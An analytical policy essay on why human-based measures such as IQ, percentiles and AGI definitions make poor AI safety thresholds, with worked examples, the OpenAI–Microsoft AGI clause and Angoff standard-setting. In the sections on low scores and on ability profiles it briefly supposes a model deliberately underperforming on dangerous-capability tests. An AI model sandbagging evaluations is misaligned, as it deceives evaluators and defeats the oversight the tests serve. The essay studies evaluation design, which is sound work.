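OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would turn a comparison with people into a rule. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, does not say who would check that companies comply or what would happen to those that don't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". But an IQ is a rank among people, and perplexity cannot provide one because even small, old language models predict text better than people do. Whoever sets the limit will need another human-based score, and the obvious ones would all work poorly as policy thresholds.

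### One peak among ten abilities

Suppose a policy requires safeguards once a system averages 60 across ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A system scores 100 in one ability and 50 in the other nine:

(100 + 9 × 50) ÷ 10 = 55

If a policy requires safeguards only for systems that average above 60 across all abilities, a system that scores very high in one ability and low in the rest can be exempt, even if that ability is the only one an attacker lacks. A system that scores 61 in every ability would need safeguards, though it may be no use to an attacker.

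Lowering the trigger doesn't help much. A system with 100 in one ability and 0 in the rest averages 10, so only a trigger of 10 or less would catch every such peak, and GPT-4 already scored well above that in 2023. Averages that penalise uneven profiles, such as the geometric mean, make the problem worse. The first system's geometric mean is about 54. That penalty is reasonable for measuring how well-rounded a system is, but here it hides the peaks the policy is meant to find.

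A threshold based on a model's highest ability score would flag any model that scores very high on a single ability, even if that ability is repeating a very long string of digits. Someone has to decide which abilities matter for which harm, because averaging scores can't determine that.

### Waiting for the last ability

A law that borrows a definition of AGI and applies only when a system reaches the human level in every ability could take effect too late. Suppose a system has everything it needs for serious cyberattacks in January 2027 but cannot form lasting memories until January 2029. The legal duty would begin two years after the danger did. A system can break into a network without some human abilities, such as good hearing, and a human accomplice can often supply whatever else is missing.

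Testing errors would add to the delay. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a capable system, the system passes all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A developer could also stay under the threshold on purpose by leaving long-term memory out of a product and letting customers add it.

These problems are a reason not to copy the all-ten-abilities definition into a safety rule. They are not a criticism of Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote it to describe AGI.

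### Rare skills and dangerous skills

A percentile measures how rare a performance is among people, which is a poor guide to how much harm a machine could do with the same ability. A trigger at the 99th percentile would apply to a machine that memorises a shuffled pack of cards in half a minute, because very few people can do that, even though the machine threatens nobody. The trigger might not apply to a machine that writes believable fake bank messages millions of times a day, which is a serious problem for banks, because a large share of adults could write such a message.

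The rank also depends on who is in the comparison group, as GPT-4's bar exam result showed. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where biology graduates average 60 and specialists average 75, both with a standard deviation of 10. The system is at the 84th percentile of graduates and the 31st of specialists. If the policy's trigger is the 80th percentile, the developer's duties depend on which group the policy names, even though the system can give a criminal the same help either way. If the policy names no group, the developer will probably get to choose one.

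### The same score at a lower price

Suppose human fraudsters persuade 5% of the people they call to give up a password, and each call costs $10 in wages. An AI system succeeds in only 2% of calls, but each call costs 10 cents.

| | Success rate | Cost per call | Cost per password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fraudster | 5% | $10 | $200 |
| AI system | 2% | $0.10 | $5 |
| The same system, after a price cut | 2% | $0.01 | $0.50 |

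On a human-based scale, the system scores below average at fraud both before and after the price cut, even though the cost of a stolen password has fallen from $200 to 50 cents. Running a thousand copies at once would multiply the number of victims again without changing the score.

A threshold can allow for this by including a budget. "Obtains a password from at least one in 100 volunteers for less than $20 each" would cover the system at either price, regardless of how many people are better at fraud.

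### Low scores with other causes

A system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure may reflect a lack of ability, a poor prompt, too short a time limit, the wrong tools or a model that held back. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the only difference was the software around the model. Whether it crossed a policy threshold of 80% would have depended on which software the evaluator used.

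How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how often the test finds the ability when it is there. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal it 70% of the time. The model fails. The chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 23%

With a test that finds the ability 95% of the time, this falls to 5%. Repeating the weaker test with a fresh set-up lowers it to 8% if the two failures are independent. They would not be if the model was deliberately underperforming, since it could do so both times.

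### How early the alarm has to sound

Even a well-run test only estimates a system's true score. Suppose the threshold is 90 and a system scores 88, with a standard error of 5. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known, there is about a 34% chance that the true score is above the threshold, because 90 is only 0.4 standard errors above 88.

The assumption that nothing else is known matters a good deal. If earlier results had led the evaluator to expect a value of about 80, give or take 5, combining that expectation with the test result would give a best estimate of 84 and about a 4% chance of being over the threshold. If the evaluator had expected about 95, the chance would be 66%. Evaluators who expect slow progress can therefore interpret the same score very differently from those who expect fast progress, so a policy should specify the calculation in advance.

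Whether a 34% chance is enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous system would be 20 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The policy should then require action at an estimate of about 82. This would cause some false alarms, because a system whose true value is 80 would score 82 or more about a third of the time.

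METR's time horizons show how large the error can be. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set of tasks. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Systems also improve between tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months. If an evaluator tests every three months, a system's horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78, between tests. The alarm must therefore be set at 1 ÷ 1.78, or about 56%, of the threshold, so that a system just below the alarm at one test does not pass the threshold before the next.

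| Time between tests | Alarm level if doubling takes 7 months | Alarm level if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 82% |
| 3 months | 74% | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |

METR earlier estimated the doubling time at seven months, and Anthropic allows at most six months between its Risk Reports. The margin for growth between tests also multiplies with the margin for uncertainty in the estimate. With quarterly tests and an upper bound 2.3 times the estimate, a cautious alarm would go off when the estimate reached 24% of the threshold. For a limit of 100 hours of skilled work, that is 24 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

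A margin based on past growth can still be too small. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A quarterly margin based on the older trend would have allowed for a fall of 0.0055, but the actual fall would have been 0.039. Margins are even harder to set for percentiles, which don't rise steadily. A system can stay near the bottom of the human range for years and then pass most of it between two tests.

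### Contracts that turn on "AGI"

The best-known rule based on a human comparison was part of a commercial agreement, OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI initially decided whether it had achieved AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an audit of AGI definitions by J. E. Aguilera Briones. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until the panel confirmed AGI. Both companies therefore had a stake in the panel's decision, since confirmation would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and give OpenAI some freedom.

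The evidence could have supported either side. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 an AGI score of 57%, while Chen and colleagues had argued in *Nature* that current models already had general intelligence. A panel of experts would have had to choose a definition before looking at any test results.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Under new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) reads the phrase about progress as the end of the AGI clause, and Quartz (2026) reports that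 Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what it is owed.

That is probably right about the money. The audit is also right that the public documents don't show why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any role. They do show that two rich companies with good lawyers replaced an AGI trigger with dates and a cap on payments. A government that had copied the same definition into law would not have been part of that negotiation.

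The June 2026 audit uses three marks to compare five kinds of AGI definition by how well they would let independent judges reach a public verdict.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
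| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching an adult on the CHC abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that AGI has no useful shared definition, gets a low mark for testability and no others. The most useful finding is that the standard of a "well-educated adult" can give opposite verdicts depending on how it is applied. Systems from 2024 and 2025 could qualify if they only had to beat such an adult at many separate, favourably chosen tasks, but not if they had to match the adult across the whole profile. People who claim that AGI has arrived often don't specify which version they are using.

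Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all the marks, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a second rater would agree. The CHC row's high mark for testability is based on a century of standardised testing, but it looks generous because grading an AI system using CHC still takes a good deal of judgment.

The marks also rate the definitions only on how well they settle whether a system is AGI, so even the definition with the best marks could make a poor safety threshold. According to the audit, false alarms are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger protection early, but not in one meant to settle a claim.

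### Setting a pass mark with judges

Examiners of nurses, pilots and pharmacists have long had to decide how good is good enough, and they have methods for this that don't depend on how many candidates pass. The best known is named after the American psychologist William Angoff. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, cites his *Scales, norms, and equivalent scores* (1971).

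In the Angoff method, expert judges picture a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across all the judges.

For a cybersecurity threshold, the borderline candidate might be an AI assistant only just good enough to get an amateur into a small company's network. Three security professionals could rate five test tasks like this:

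| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the machines on a network | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Find a weak password | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Use a published flaw | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Move to a second machine | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Go unnoticed for a day | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Expected score | 3.00 | 2.70 | 3.30 |

The average is 3.0 out of 5, so the threshold is 60%. The judges' totals have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of the average is 0.3 ÷ √3 = 0.17 tasks, or about 3.5 percentage points. With 12 judges who disagreed as much, the standard error would be 1.7 points. Panels usually discuss their differences, look at real results and then rate the questions again.

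The method has a weakness when the candidate is an AI system, because judges have little experience of systems that are barely dangerous. An experienced nurse, by comparison, has supervised plenty of barely competent beginners. Judges will also tend to assume that tasks get harder for the candidate in the same order as for people, but the order is often different for models.

Trials can correct the judges' estimates. Suppose amateurs attack a practice network with the help of five older models, whose scores on the test are 30, 41, 52, 63 and 70. If only the last two models help much, the threshold belongs between 52 and 63, and a cautious evaluator will put it just above 52. Examiners call this the contrasting-groups method. It replaces some of the judges' guesswork with evidence about the harm, though five models are a small sample and the trials are expensive.

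A total also has the same problem as an average, because a system could reach 60% with any three of the five tasks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a medical study of whether examiners of clinical skills should let strengths fully make up for weaknesses. If every step of an attack is essential, the evaluator could set a separate pass mark for each step the attacker cannot manage alone.

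When people or language models grade the answers, their disagreements add another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when release depends on the score. It objects to a widely used older scale that calls anything above 0.61 "substantial", because the scale came from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. The proposed minimums are also partly a matter of judgment, but they become stricter as more depends on the score.

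### From ability to task to harm

A pass mark is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the test has something to do with the harm. For the telephone fraud, the argument would have three parts:

- **Ability:** the system can hold a conversation and work out what the other person believes.
- **Task:** it persuades one volunteer in 50 to give up a password, at 10 cents a call.
- **Harm:** stolen passwords at that price let criminals empty accounts faster than banks can stop them.

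A policy threshold needs separate evidence for a system's ability, its success at a harmful task, and the harm that results. A high score for understanding other minds does not show that a system can keep up a false identity on the telephone, especially because human tests may not measure the same ability in a model. Success at deceiving volunteers does not show that the system will empty real people's bank accounts. If banks require a second login step that the caller cannot get past, the harm falls even though the system's scores have not changed.

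A human-based score covers only the first part. A limit on perplexity is even more indirect, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. According to Larsen and colleagues, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) lists perplexity's distance from actionable evaluations as one of the measure's difficulties.

For some harms, a developer can directly measure what it is worried about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these requires judging whether the system is as clever as a person, and a company could set a threshold on each. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the measures. Lorica argues that the first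 two measures deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

Ability profiles can still help evaluators decide what to test next. Suppose a new model's planning score rises from 40 to 75 while its other scores hardly change. That increase alone would not justify restricting the model, but plans that used to fail after an hour may now last for days, so evaluators would have good reason to rerun the long cyberattack exercises and the tests of unsupervised research. Those tests are criterion-referenced, and their results determine whether safeguards are necessary.

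A high score on an ability profile can justify additional tests, but a low score should never be a reason to skip a test for a specific danger, because ability lists leave out many dangerous skills and a model may underperform accidentally or deliberately. Comparing a model with its predecessor also requires fewer assumptions about the profile than comparing it with people, as long as the test works the same way for both models.

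### What human-based scores are good for

The best argument for human-based scores is that people understand them. A minister who hears that a system completed 31 of 50 tasks won't know whether that is good, but will understand that it did better than most qualified accountants on the same tasks. Human-based scores also give developers who use different tests a common point of comparison, provided that they use the same kind of human sample.

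Rarity can matter for safety too. If 8,000 people in the world can do something dangerous, a system that lets 8 million people do it multiplies the number of potential attackers by a thousand. If half of all adults can already do it, a system can at most double the number. A count of capable people therefore helps estimate how much a system adds, once other evidence has shown that the skill is dangerous and that ordinary users can get it from the system.

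Broad change is harder to detect with tests of particular dangers. If systems rose from below the human median to above it in eight of ten abilities within a year, perhaps no single result would be alarming, but schools, employers and tax authorities would want to know. The right response would be to look more closely at jobs and at the tests themselves, and a percentile is precise enough for that even if it is off by ten points.

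However, the public can read too much into a human-based score. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) warned that people easily conclude that a program which passes a test has the intelligence of a person who passes it. Its example was a 2013 paper titled "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System", which many readers took as a claim about verbal or even general intelligence. A minister who hears that a system scored "better than most accountants" may make the same mistake and assume that it would notice a missing invoice.

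The arguments for human-based scores support using them to explain results to the public, follow broad trends, plan for changes in work and choose which tests to run next. The scores can also help estimate how many more people a system would enable to cause a known harm. These arguments don't support using the scores to clear a system for release, or in a contract where one side profits from the verdict.
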